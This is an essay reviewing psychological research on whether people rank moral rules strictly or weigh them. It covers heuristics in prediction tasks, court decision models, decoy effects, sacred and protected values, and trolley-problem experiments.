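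Bröder's design made the heuristic easier to use. Participants knew the validity of each fact from the start, and could buy the facts only in order of validity. Newell and Shanks removed both aids in their first experiment. Sixteen participants spent 60 rounds learning which facts were useful, then had another 120 rounds in which they could buy facts in any order. Each fact cost a penny. A correct prediction earned five pence in one group and ten in the other. The five-pence group, for whom each fact cost more relative to the reward, bought fewer facts.

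Participants followed the search rule only loosely. If they had always bought facts in order from best to worst, the average ranks of their purchases would have been 1, 2, 3 and 4. The actual averages were 2.21, 2.23, 2.82 and 2.66. In two further experiments, participants followed the rule almost perfectly. Across all three experiments, take-the-best was more common when facts cost more, when participants knew the validities, and when the facts alone determined the outcome.

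The stopping rule did worse, as many participants went on buying facts after they had found one that separated the two companies. In another experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, 38 percent kept paying for a fact that had no predictive value. This matters for moral ranking because the stopping rule distinguishes ranking from weighing. A person who weighs reasons might also look at the most important one first, but would then consider the others.

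People also change methods when another one earns them more. Bröder and colleagues varied how much participants could earn by using take-the-best instead of a weighted sum. Across 11 conditions from several studies, the share of participants using take-the-best rose with its relative payoff, with a correlation of 0.83. The switch was far from complete, and participants who were used to one method often kept it after the payoffs changed. Bröder also tried 15 personality measures, and none predicted which method a person would use. It would therefore be risky to infer from one task that someone is a ranker by temperament.

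Time pressure and recall from memory also push people toward ranking. Under time pressure, participants in a 1999 study by Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage concentrated on the most valid facts and compared companies one fact at a time. Newell and Shanks note that this pattern fits elimination by aspects as well as take-the-best. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had participants memorize facts about the suspects in an invented criminal case and later judge from memory who was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was more common here than in tasks that displayed all the facts on a screen, especially when participants had learned the facts as words instead of pictures.

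Some psychologists doubt that people switch between separate methods. They propose that a person gathers evidence until it favors one option by a certain margin. Someone who requires a small margin stops after one good reason and appears to rank reasons, while someone who requires a large margin considers every reason and appears to weigh them. Existing data are not enough to determine whether people switch methods or adjust their margins. If they adjust their margins, even those who stop early have no strict ranking, since they would consider more reasons if they wanted to be more certain.

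### What people choose, where they look and how long they take

Brandstätter and colleagues supported the priority heuristic mainly with data on people's choices. In 260 problems from four datasets, it predicted the majority's choice better than ten other heuristics and cumulative prospect theory, the leading theory of how people weigh outcomes against probabilities. They also reported that people took longer on problems in which the heuristic requires checking more reasons.

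Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch argued in 2008 that most of those problems could not distinguish the priority heuristic from prospect theory. Hogarth and Karelaia's count of attribute pairs showed the same limitation. Glöckner and Betsch ran three studies that included gambles for which the two theories predict different choices. The heuristic predicted choices accurately where the theories agreed but very poorly where they disagreed. Decision times and information search also fitted prospect theory better.

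Birnbaum's tests apply whichever weighing model is the rival and whatever order a person ranks the reasons in. One tests whether two small changes add up to reverse a choice. Another changes a feature that both gambles share, such as the chance of winning. Someone who ranks reasons would treat the equal chances as a tie and go on to the prizes, so raising or lowering the shared chance should not affect the choice. In four studies, most people combined small changes, and most let the shared feature affect their choice. Improvements on lower-ranked reasons also overturned decisions that a higher-ranked reason should have settled. Very few people showed the circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) that the priority heuristic predicts.

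Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen (2008) recorded what people looked at before choosing between two gambles. Each prize and probability was hidden until the participant moved a mouse over it. Someone who follows the priority heuristic should move back and forth between the gambles to compare their smallest gains and their probabilities. Most moves were instead between a prize and its probability within one gamble, as expected if people were combining the two.

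People can let several reasons count without multiplying and adding in their heads as a weighted-sum model does. In 2013 Yin Su and colleagues compared the eye movements of people choosing freely with those of people who had to work out a weighted sum, and the two patterns differed.

The best evidence for ranking comes from response times. Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky (2007) trained people to compare pairs of objects on several attributes, in a task where take-the-best and a full weighing gave the same answers, so choices alone could not show which method people used. Response times could help, because people using take-the-best should be quick when an important attribute differs, while people weighing all the attributes should be quick when the total evidence strongly favors one object. Judging by these times, the great majority appeared to use take-the-best, or a looser version in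 which the order of attributes varies a little. However, they had practiced at length with feedback on their answers, and few people get such training in moral judgment.

### From predicting shares to moral behavior

None of these experiments involved a moral question, so applying their findings to moral rules relies on analogy. The analogy is reasonable to the extent that people use the same mental shortcuts for every kind of problem. It is weaker where the problems differ, because people can check a cue's accuracy against experience but can't check a moral rule's importance that way.

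A typical moral psychology survey describes a dilemma in a few sentences, leaves all the facts on the screen and sets no time limit. In the findings on cost, time and memory, the fewest people used take-the-best under these conditions. If moral judgment follows the same pattern, surveys will overstate how compensatory judgments are when someone such as a nurse or a police officer has to decide in seconds from partial knowledge.

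Gigerenzer makes the case for the analogy in *Moral Satisficing* (2010). Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option without trying to find the best one, and Gigerenzer uses it for all decisions by heuristic. He argues that nobody can calculate the best action when the possible consequences and their probabilities are unknown, as they usually are outside the laboratory. In his view, people therefore rely on heuristics for much of their moral behavior, though not all of it, and sometimes get better results than they would by calculating. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) makes a related proposal, also theoretical, that treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for minds with limited resources.

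Gigerenzer's main example is organ donation. About 28 percent of Americans and 12 percent of Germans had signed a donor card, while 99.9 percent of people in France and Austria were potential donors. Americans and Germans have to opt in, while the French and Austrians are potential donors by default unless they opt out. Gigerenzer concludes that most people in all four countries follow the same heuristic, which is to do nothing if there is a default. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, more than 80 percent of Americans ended up as donors when donation was the default, and only about half as many when it was not, even though choosing against the default took no effort.

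This is good evidence that people make a morally important decision without weighing everything that bears on it, but not that they rank moral rules. Keeping the default involves no list or ordering of rules, and it leads to opposite results in Germany and Austria. Gigerenzer argues that people mostly rely on general social heuristics, such as copying their peers, rather than specifically moral rules like "don't kill". If his whole account is right, there is reason to doubt that an ordering of moral rules lies behind moral behavior. He calls the essay an invitation to discussion, not a fully developed theory.

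### Bail and traffic courts

Court decisions are more relevant to the question because they are real and affect people's liberty. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of bail decisions in two British courts. One weighed all the relevant information, as due process would require. The other was a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, any of which can settle the decision.

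In one court, the tree's first question was whether the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions. The second was whether the previous court had been strict, and the third was whether the police had. The tree predicted a strict decision at the first yes, and unconditional bail if all three answers were no. Later answers cannot undo an earlier one, so the tree works like a lexicographic ordering applied to a single case. It predicted the decisions better than the weighing model did in both courts.

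Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because the tree could use whichever number of questions fitted the data best, while the weighing model had to use every variable. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, addressed this objection using 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges. They gave both models the same freedom, fitted them to a random half of the cases, tested them on the other half and repeated this 50 times.

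They did not reproduce Dhami's result. When they built the heuristic as Dhami had, the weighing model did significantly better. When they improved the heuristic, the two models did about equally well. The heuristic's advantage was that it used fewer than two variables on average, while the weighing model needed between six and nine. But neither model explained much, so their similar performance is weak evidence about how the judges reasoned. In the tests used to choose the best version of the heuristic, its average accuracy was between 57 and 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

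Both studies also show that a model of legal decisions can be very different from an ordering of moral rules. Dhami described the British judges as "passing the buck", because the top reasons in the tree were other officials' decisions, which were not significantly related to the facts of the case. For one of the Israeli judges, the strongest predictor of a heavy sentence was that the defendant was Arab and did not appear in court. Such defendants received a heavier-than-median punishment 89 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 49 percent for absent Jewish defendants and for defendants of either group who appeared. The judge probably would not have defended this as a moral priority. Leiser and Schatzberg asked the two Israeli judges how they made their decisions, but both declined to discuss it.

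Researchers have also applied formal heuristics to moral judgments outside the courts. Anna Coenen and Julian Marewski used them to predict judgments of corporate responsibility, and some people who have to allocate kidneys report using their own shortcuts. Researchers can test such models directly on moral judgments, which is better than extrapolating from choices between gambles, but a good fit would show only that people choose as if they followed the heuristic.

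### Ethical choices with a decoy

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, ran controlled experiments on choices that affect other people's welfare. They wanted to know whether an option that hardly anyone picks can change the choice between two others. In one scenario, a hurricane has destroyed most of a town's houses, and the participant has to choose a rescue plan:

| Plan | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
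|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25 |
| B | 30% | 33 |
| Decoy near A | 40% | 22 |
| Decoy near B | 25% | 33 |

Each participant saw A and B twice, once with each decoy. Each decoy is plainly worse than the plan it is near, so neither should affect the choice. A person who ranks the chance of success first will choose A both times, and one who ranks the number of people first will choose B both times. Someone who multiplies the two gets 10 expected lives for A and 9.9 for B, so will also choose A both times. Adding slack, as Skalse and colleagues do in their learning agents, makes no difference because neither decoy sets a new best score on either attribute. Elimination by aspects also predicts no effect, because neither decoy has an attraction that the plan beside it lacks.

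Most of the 51 participants' choices were consistent, but when people did switch between A and B, they tended to choose whichever plan made the decoy look bad. With decoys that were worse on one attribute, 84 percent of the switches went in this direction. Carelessness alone should have produced about 50 percent. With control decoys, which were worse than both plans, the figure was 33 percent.

Two larger online experiments, with 475 and 456 participants, extended the design to other dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from a crowded jail or whether to buy a cheaper laptop from a company that treats its workers badly. The effect appeared in only some scenarios. In the last experiment, participants chose consistently in about four pairs out of five, switched toward the plan that beat the decoy in about one pair in ten, and switched the other way half as often. Neither a fixed ranking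 nor a fixed weighted sum can account for everybody's choices, and the consistent majority could be using either, so the result does not favor weighing over ranking.

Hao and Lewis discuss how people rank the levels within one attribute. For example, they asked 57 students which motives for theft were more excusable. More than half put a sick child first, then a sick parent, then a friend's sick pet, and last a gambling debt. Individual differences in these orders helped explain why the decoys worked better in some scenarios than in others. A student who finds stealing for a parent more excusable than stealing for a child will see a different prisoner as the decoy. These results don't show whether people rank the thief's motive above the victim's age, which is the kind of priority a lexicographic ordering of rules requires.

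In the second experiment, an overwhelming majority released a man who had robbed a teenager to buy medicine for his sick child, as if motive took priority over the victim's age. In the scenarios about laptops and boots, participants leaned heavily toward companies that treated their workers better. Hao and Lewis suspected that the ages and prices had been too close together, so they widened the gaps for the third experiment. Participants choosing laptops or boots then switched between companies in the direction expected from the decoys. Someone who always put workers' treatment above price would not have switched. However, the third experiment had new participants and differed from the second in other ways, so the change cannot be attributed to the prices alone.

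## Refusing to trade: research on sacred and protected values

Someone who ranks moral rules strictly should refuse to give up any of a higher good for any amount of a lower one. Many people say they would refuse such trades when the higher good is a human life, an old forest or their own integrity. Psychologists call a value "protected" or "sacred" when someone says it must not be traded, whatever the benefit. They have tested these refusals with surveys, real money and brain scanners, and the results depend heavily on how they ask.

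### Asking people what they would never trade

Economists were the first to encounter this problem, when they used surveys to value things without a market price, such as a nature reserve. They asked people how much they would pay to keep it or accept for its loss. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes the answers as too incoherent to guide policy. Respondents offered no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one. When asked about compensation for a loss, people treated the money as a bribe and said no amount would be enough.

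Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied the refusal to trade itself. The usual questionnaire names an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and gives three answers: I do not object; it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough; it is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer counts as having a protected value. Iliev and colleagues found that about a third of the Northwestern University students they surveyed picked it for abortion.

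Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, not from a view of which outcomes are best. They predicted several further properties:

- Quantity insensitivity. People give the same judgment however much harm is at stake, so destroying one species by a single act is as bad as destroying a hundred.
- Agent relativity. People care about their own part in the harm. For example, Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe people who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference to the forests.
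- Moral obligation. People think the rule binds everyone, including those who reject it.
- Anger at the thought of a trade.
- Denial that a trade is ever necessary, often through wishful thinking.

A lexicographic ordering implies refusal to trade and, when the top rule is yes-or-no, quantity insensitivity. It does not imply the other properties of protected values. For example, a person can rank forests above money without getting angry at someone who doesn't. These other properties therefore support Baron and Spranca's account, in which protected values are prohibitions on acts, more than they support strict ranking in general.

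Lim and Baron looked for these properties among 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found them in all three countries, though the countries differed in which values people protected. Political groups also differ in the values they protect. Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, measured how willing 224 Italians were to neglect moral norms for money. Participants on the left were more willing than those in the center or on the right to compromise on loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents to an older American scale state how much money it would take to get them to kick a dog in the head, but Italian students in a pilot study objected that several of the scale's items described crimes or cruelty, which nearly everyone would refuse.

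A single answer to the standard question is also an unreliable measure of what a person thinks. Bartels (2007), in *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, asked participants the same 23 protected-value questions twice within one academic quarter. The average correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was only 0.35.

### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

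The psychologist Philip Tetlock sorts trade-offs by whether the values on each side are sacred or secular. In a routine trade-off, both are secular, as when a family gives up a holiday to pay for a car. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as money, and a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another.

In 2000 Tetlock and colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who could either save the life of a boy named Johnny or save the hospital $1 million. As Iliev and colleagues recount, participants disliked an administrator who chose the money, even more so if the decision had been slow and difficult. In another version, the administrator could save either Johnny or a second boy. Participants judged this administrator more kindly and preferred a slow decision to a quick one, whichever boy survived.

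People's dislike of slow decisions about money makes sense if they expect a decent administrator to rank life above money, since such a person would have nothing to think over. Di Battista and colleagues review research finding that taboo trade-offs also feel easier to decide than routine ones. Taboo trade-offs should feel easy to anyone who stops at the first rule on which the options differ, but just as easy to someone who weighs life against money and gives life an enormous weight.

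Even considering a taboo trade-off, such as trading human life for money, seems to bother people. Participants who had evaluated such trade-offs later became more willing to sign up for organ donation programs, a response Tetlock calls moral cleansing.

People's objections to a taboo trade-off can weaken when someone describes it differently. Tetlock (2005) told participants who firmly opposed markets in human organs that sales would be legal only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that poor people would get financial help when they needed a transplant and protection from having to sell their own organs. Of those who had treated the ban as sacred, 40 percent changed their minds.

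This result contradicts what these people first said, but it is compatible with a strict ranking. A person who ranks saving lives above keeping organs off the market, and keeping organs off the market above money, will reject organ sales as a business but accept them as a way to save lives. The other 60 percent either ranked the ban on sales above saving lives or did not believe the assurances.

### When refusing costs something

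People risk nothing by telling a researcher that a value is beyond price. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied people with more at stake. They asked Israelis and Palestinians to judge peace deals that required a compromise over something many of them held sacred. Among those who did hold it sacred, adding money to the deal increased opposition. They were less opposed when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

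A strict ranking of land above money does not predict that participants would like a deal less when it included money. Two deals that give up the same land tie on land, so someone with this ranking should prefer the one that comes with money. Participants who liked that deal less must have been reacting to the offer of money. We could make the ranking fit by adding a rule against *selling* land, which only the paid deal breaks, but then participants are objecting partly to the sale itself as well as to the loss of the land.

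Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned the brains of 30 men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. They classed a value as sacred for a man if he refused any material incentive to give it up and social influence did not change his position. On average, the men rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values that mattered in their community. When rating sacred values, they answered faster and showed less activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to calculating costs and benefits. Six months later, the researchers reached 18 of the men and found that the new classifications of their values closely matched the old ones (a correlation of 0.90).

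However, a person can refuse to trade a value away and still adjust how much to sacrifice for it. Hamid and colleagues told the men, falsely, that other Pakistanis in Barcelona were less willing to fight and die for certain values. The men then rated their own willingness lower, and the drop did not detectably differ between sacred values and others.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) had 43 participants, 32 of them in a scanner, read 62 pairs of opposed statements and choose one from each. Some pairs were trivial, such as being a Coke drinker or a Pepsi drinker, while others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants learned afterwards that they could sell any of their answers for real money by signing a document that stated the opposite.

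The sale was an auction decided by dice rolls. For each answer, a participant either named an asking price between $1 and $100 or kept the answer out of the auction. The participant then rolled two ten-sided dice to get a number up to 100. If the roll was above the asking price, the answer sold for the amount rolled, not the asking price. Participants who asked for more than their true price therefore only risked missing a good sale, while those who asked for less risked selling for too little. Berns and colleagues counted the answers that participants kept out of the auction as sacred.

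On average, participants offered to sell 59 percent of their answers, but individuals ranged from 8 to 100 percent. Most responses were at one of two extremes, a price of $1 or a refusal to sell. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, participants stood by 96 percent of the answers they had refused to sell. They said they had based 73 percent of these answers on right and wrong, compared with 28 percent of the answers they had offered for sale.

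The scans came from the start of the experiment, when participants were only reading the statements and did not know about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to moral judgment and to retrieving rules. Statements they later offered for sale produced more activity in parietal regions that were also more active when participants decided by costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules, not as very large utilities.

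The scans are decent evidence of how people think about these statements when they first read them, but weaker evidence that no offer would succeed, because a person can recall a rule and then weigh it against something else. The auction doesn't show that no offer would succeed either. Each participant's payment was the average over all the answers, so selling one of the 62 for the full $100 would have added only about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that a limit above $100 would have made little difference, because few people asked for prices near it. But a price near $100 almost never leads to a sale, so people whose true price was that high had little reason to enter the auction.

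In *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022) tested whether people who call their integrity non-tradable act accordingly. They surveyed 225 students at a French business school, who came to a laboratory about three weeks later to play an anonymous bribery game. A third played citizens, who could offer a bribe of 1 to 20 tokens for a corrupt service worth 16. Another third played officials, who stated which of the possible bribes they would accept. The rest played other members of society, who lost money each time a bribe went through. Accepting a bribe cost an official 5 tokens, and three tokens were worth one euro, so an official could gain at most 5 euros.

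Of the 76 citizens, 60 offered a bribe, and 63 of the 76 officials were willing to accept at least one. The survey had asked students how far they agreed that integrity is a value "that one should not sacrifice, no matter the benefits", and with three similar statements. Their answers had almost no correlation with offering bribes (−0.04) or accepting them (−0.03). On a second measure, students who judged the bribery in two workplace stories more blameworthy and outrageous were less likely to accept bribes, though the correlation was weak (−0.21), and they were not reliably less likely to offer them.

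This is a poor result for strict ranking, since the survey items that come closest to stating a ranking did not predict who would give in for a few euros in the study by Tanner and colleagues. Some students may have thought that a game with tokens did not involve their integrity, although the instructions used words such as "bribe" and "public official". Only 13 officials turned down every bribe, so any estimate of what distinguished them is rough.

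### When refusal gives way

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people call a value absolute because they haven't tried to think of exceptions. In their first experiment they interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or dumping a factory's trash in a river. The students called 57 percent of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each of these acceptable. They came up with some in 53 percent of cases but often kept their original answer, and gave up about 10 percent of their protected values.

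Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "labile and amenable to challenge", although their figures show that nine out of ten survived this challenge. In a second experiment, 50 people online could choose among several reasons for calling an action acceptable or unacceptable. They said in only 38 percent of cases that they could not imagine any situation where the action would be acceptable, and in 30 percent that it would be acceptable if it saved a human life. Many people apparently take "no matter how great the benefits" to mean money or convenience, not lives.

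Iliev and colleagues make a similar point with wedding rings. Students say they would not sell theirs, even for far more than market value. They would probably sell if their husband or wife needed a kidney transplant, but this would hardly show that the ring had meant nothing to them. Nor would it show that they weigh the ring against money, because a person can strictly rank a spouse's life above the ring and the ring above money. Such exceptions show that a value is not absolute, but they are consistent with a strict ranking of several values.

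People's responses to small risks are harder to reconcile with a ranking. Participants in Baron and Leshner's later experiments said the amount of harm made no difference to their protected values, yet they treated fewer values as protected when the harm was smaller or less likely. As Iliev and colleagues describe it, once the probability of harm was low enough, people with a protected value behaved much like people without one. A strict ranking would need a cut-off for small risks to fit these results.

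Some researchers call sacred values "pseudo-sacred" because people describe them as absolute but will trade them under the right conditions. In negotiations, a person can gain by pretending that a concession is unthinkable, and people with sacred values also accept indirect trades. Iliev and colleagues don't conclude from this that the values are fake. They think a value can be important to someone's identity even if how strictly the person holds to it depends on the situation.

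Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin tested strict ranking more directly, using decoys like those in Hao and Lewis's rescue plans. Participants chose which of three programs to fund. Each program helped two causes, such as saving children from starvation and saving mammal species from extinction. One program, the decoy, was slightly worse than one of the others on both counts. Under strict ranking, someone who protects children's lives but not species should consider only the number of children saved, so the decoy should have no effect. But decoys shifted choices just as much for people who protected one of the two causes as for people who protected both or neither. A possible defense of strict ranking is that a rule against *causing* starvation may not determine which charity to support.

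### Does the amount of harm matter?

Quantity insensitivity is the most surprising of the predicted properties, because it implies that the people who care most about fish are the least sensitive to how many species die out. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in 1999 with a problem about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants said whether they would open it, then gave the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they still would. Dividing that number by 20 gives a threshold between 0 and 1, and researchers read a low threshold as insensitivity to quantity. People with a protected value for fish species had lower thresholds than people without one.

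Both choices in this problem lose fish species, so the threshold a strict ranking predicts depends on its top rule. If a person's top rule is to lose as few species as possible, the threshold should be close to 1. If the top rule is never to cause an extinction, it should be 0. A threshold in between suggests that the person has an exchange rate between killing some species and letting others die.

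Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, compared two ways of asking. They gave 74 students the dam problem and two others. In one, the student could trade a smaller area of forest to a logging company to save a larger one. In the other, the student could redirect food trucks to a refugee camp where they would save more people. Half the students answered Ritov and Baron's questions. The other half answered yes or no to five levels of harm in turn, such as 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species lost downstream, and Bartels and Medin took the highest level they accepted as the threshold. Bartels gives the average thresholds for students with and without a protected value:

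| Problem | Naming a limit: not protected | Naming a limit: protected | Five levels: not protected | Five levels: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Forests | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Dam | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Students with protected values accepted less harm than other students when they had to name a limit, but more when they went through the five levels. The differences were reliable for the forests and the dam, where having a protected value accounted for 11 to 13 percent of the variation in thresholds. They were not reliable for the food trucks, perhaps because 78 percent of students had a protected value there, leaving few without one for comparison. Across all three problems, the number of relevant protected values a student had correlated with the average threshold at −0.57 when students named a limit and at +0.38 when they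 went through the levels.

Bartels and Medin attribute the reversal to attention. A question about whether to open the dam at all makes people think about the act, while a series of questions with rising numbers suggests that some trade is normal and makes them think about the results. People who care more about fish then respond more strongly to whichever of the two they are thinking about. Similarly, someone may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but insist on the best price once they decide to sell.

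The reversal may not be robust, because Baron and Ritov failed to reproduce it in an internet experiment. Baron also pointed out that a student who says yes to all five levels, or no to all of them, may be ignoring the numbers. A high threshold would then reflect a preference for acting rather than sensitivity to quantity. But under both methods, students with protected values accepted far more harm on average than a strict ban on causing it would allow. In the forest problem, students who had called such destruction unacceptable whatever the benefits were willing to sacrifice an average of 320 square miles to save 1,000. If some of them answered zero, others must have accepted more than 320.

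The wording of a question can also change how much weight people give to quantity. Sonya Sachdeva and Medin asked whether it is less wrong for some harm to happen than for twice as much to happen, and also asked the logically equivalent question of whether it is worse for twice as much to happen. With "less wrong", people with protected values took quantity into account in 38 percent of cases, and people without them in 48 percent. With "worse", the figures were 84 and 74 percent. Wording had a similar effect on Palestinians who endorsed jihadist actions. They judged either whether God has less love for a martyr who kills one enemy than for one who kills ten, or whether God has more love for the one who kills ten.

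Part of the trouble may be that the standard question lumps different rules together. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with protected values about the environment tended to prefer action, and more often felt a duty to act than a prohibition on acting. Someone with a duty to protect fish will open the dam, while someone with a prohibition on killing fish will leave it shut, though both may give the same survey answer. People with strong protected values also gave the same answers whether the outcomes appeared as gains or losses, while people with few protected values did not. Context matters too, as Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected approval of harmful decisions when people judged each decision alone.

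### Infinite weight, large weight or social norm

At least three explanations could fit these refusals. A person may give the sacred value infinite weight, which amounts to ranking it strictly above everything else. The weight may be finite but so large that ordinary offers never outweigh it. Or the refusal may come from a social norm against being seen to calculate about certain things, whatever the person's weights are.

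Critics point out that nobody gives a value infinite weight in practice. Iliev and colleagues imagine a parent who gives a child's safety infinite weight and so should be willing to break into a closed drugstore, and risk jail, to get a thermometer and check whether the child has a fever. Bartels suggests that a country that valued human life above everything would need a speed limit of 15 miles per hour and cars made of foam. These examples count against giving outcomes infinite weight, but not against a strict rule about one's own acts, because a person can obey "do not kill" without giving up anything for other people's safety. Since Baron and Spranca think that protected values are rules about acts, the better evidence against infinite weight is that people relax these values when the harm is small or unlikely.

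A large finite weight easily explains both that relaxation and why people turn down small payments to sign away their beliefs. It explains the angry reactions less well. If money has any positive weight, adding some to a peace deal should make the deal slightly better, but it made some Israelis and Palestinians more opposed. Lim and Baron also found that strength of feeling alone did not account for protected values, though it should if protected values were just large weights.

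A norm against calculating explains why people resent being offered money, why they dislike an administrator who takes a long time to choose money over a child's life, and why describing an organ market as a way to save lives makes it more acceptable. It would also explain why students who called their integrity non-tradable took bribes as readily as others in an anonymous game. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, argues that protected values are often "moralistic" goals, which people try to impose on others regardless of their true interests. This fits the finding that people think their protected values apply to everyone.

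However, some evidence suggests that the norm is not only a matter of appearances, because protected values seem to affect people even when they have no audience to impress. Lim and Baron found no sign that posturing explained their results. Iliev and Medin timed students as they named the colors of printed words. Students who considered abortion an important issue were slower with words such as "fetus" than with neutral words, whichever side they were on, while other students showed no difference. It is hard to see how or why anyone would fake this delay. People can also follow a norm sincerely and feel that they have done something wrong when they catch themselves calculating.

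A large finite weight, combined with a sincere norm against open calculation, explains more of these findings than an infinite weight does. This conclusion is tentative because researchers cannot run the most relevant experiment, which would be to offer people a fortune to betray what they hold most sacred. The militants in Barcelona and the participants in Ginges and Atran's experiments come closest to people who might refuse any offer, but the offers they received were hypothetical.

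### When two sacred values collide

A strict ranking handles taboo trade-offs easily by putting life above money, but tragic trade-offs are much harder for it. On average, students in Baron and Leshner's first experiment called about seven of 13 actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Taken literally, each prohibition outweighs any benefit, including a benefit to the values behind the other six. But only one value can rank first in a strict ranking, so at least six of the seven prohibitions would sometimes have to yield to a higher-ranked value.

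People rarely notice that their protected values can conflict, because most of these values forbid actions. A person can obey rules against cutting down forests, dumping trash and exposing workers to dangerous chemicals by doing none of these things. The conflict appears only when doing nothing also breaks a rule. Baron and Leshner's participants tended to think that their protected values did not conflict in reality.

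When sacred values conflict, a strict ranking gives too simple an answer. If the two values have different ranks, the higher one wins at once, and losing the lower one should not make the choice harder. Yet Tetlock's participants thought better of an administrator who took time to choose which of two boys to save than of one who chose quickly. If both sides involve the same value, as with the two boys, the options tie and the next rule decides. A hospital that ranks lives first and money second should then save whichever boy is cheaper to treat. The people who were appalled at trading Johnny's life for $1 million would probably not approve of that reasoning either, even though it follows from putting life above money.

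A partial order, which gives neither value priority, avoids this. It describes the predicament well but does not determine a choice, and people in such situations do make one. Baron and Leshner found that people resolved conflicts between protected values the same way they resolved conflicts between ordinary values. In their interviews with students, the two most common recommendations were to always put human life first and to choose whatever does the least damage. The first is a strict ranking, at least at the top. The second requires some way to compare, say, the loss of a forest with the pollution of a river, and students recommended it for values they had just called absolute.

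## Whether numbers and probabilities can override a moral rule

Putting human life first, as many of Baron and Leshner's students recommended, doesn't settle a choice in which lives are at stake either way. "Do not kill" and "save as many people as possible" both put life first, but they conflict whenever killing one person would save several others. Someone who ranks the rule against killing strictly above saving lives should refuse to kill, or to take even a tiny risk of killing, however many people it would save. In experiments that vary the numbers and the probabilities, most people accept the killing or the risk once enough lives are at stake. Roughly a fifth to a quarter still refuse at the largest numbers.

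### The switch and the footbridge

Most of these experiments use variants of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People usually approve of throwing the switch more than pushing the man. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) asked 84 people which option was morally better, and 55 percent chose to throw the switch, while 24 percent chose to push the man.

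In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Someone whose top rule is to minimize deaths should act in both, and someone whose top rule is never to cause a death should act in neither. To treat the cases differently, a person who ranks rules strictly needs a narrower top rule, such as a ban on using someone's body as a tool. Such a rule can rank first, so treating the cases differently is not evidence against ranking. However, few people seem to put minimizing deaths first. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* reports that most participants called throwing the switch acceptable but not required, whereas anyone who put minimizing deaths first would have to call it required.

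As Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, point out, researchers have usually read a refusal to push as a sign of an absolute rule, although a threshold deontologist may refuse too. Consider four people who face three choices:

| Person | Kill 99 to save 100 | Kill 1 to save 5 | Kill 1 to save 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks "never kill" first | refuses | refuses | refuses |
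| Ranks "fewest deaths" first | kills | kills | kills |
| Kills to save more than 3 times as many | refuses | kills | kills |
| Kills to save more than 20 times as many | refuses | refuses | kills |

The standard trolley question, the middle one, splits the four people into two pairs, each with one strict ranker and one person with a threshold. *Sidetracked by trolleys* argues that most people would probably push one man to save a thousand. If so, people who refuse to push him to save five have the same kind of rule as people who agree to, and differ only in how much harm it takes to override it.

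### Raising the number of lives

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the numbers in a story about a man who can save people from a terrorist attack only with a plan that kills bystanders. Each of 110 participants read one version and rated whether he should act, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). If any rating above zero counts as approval, 27 percent approved of killing 99 to save 100, 48 percent of killing one to save two, and 80 percent of killing one to save 100.

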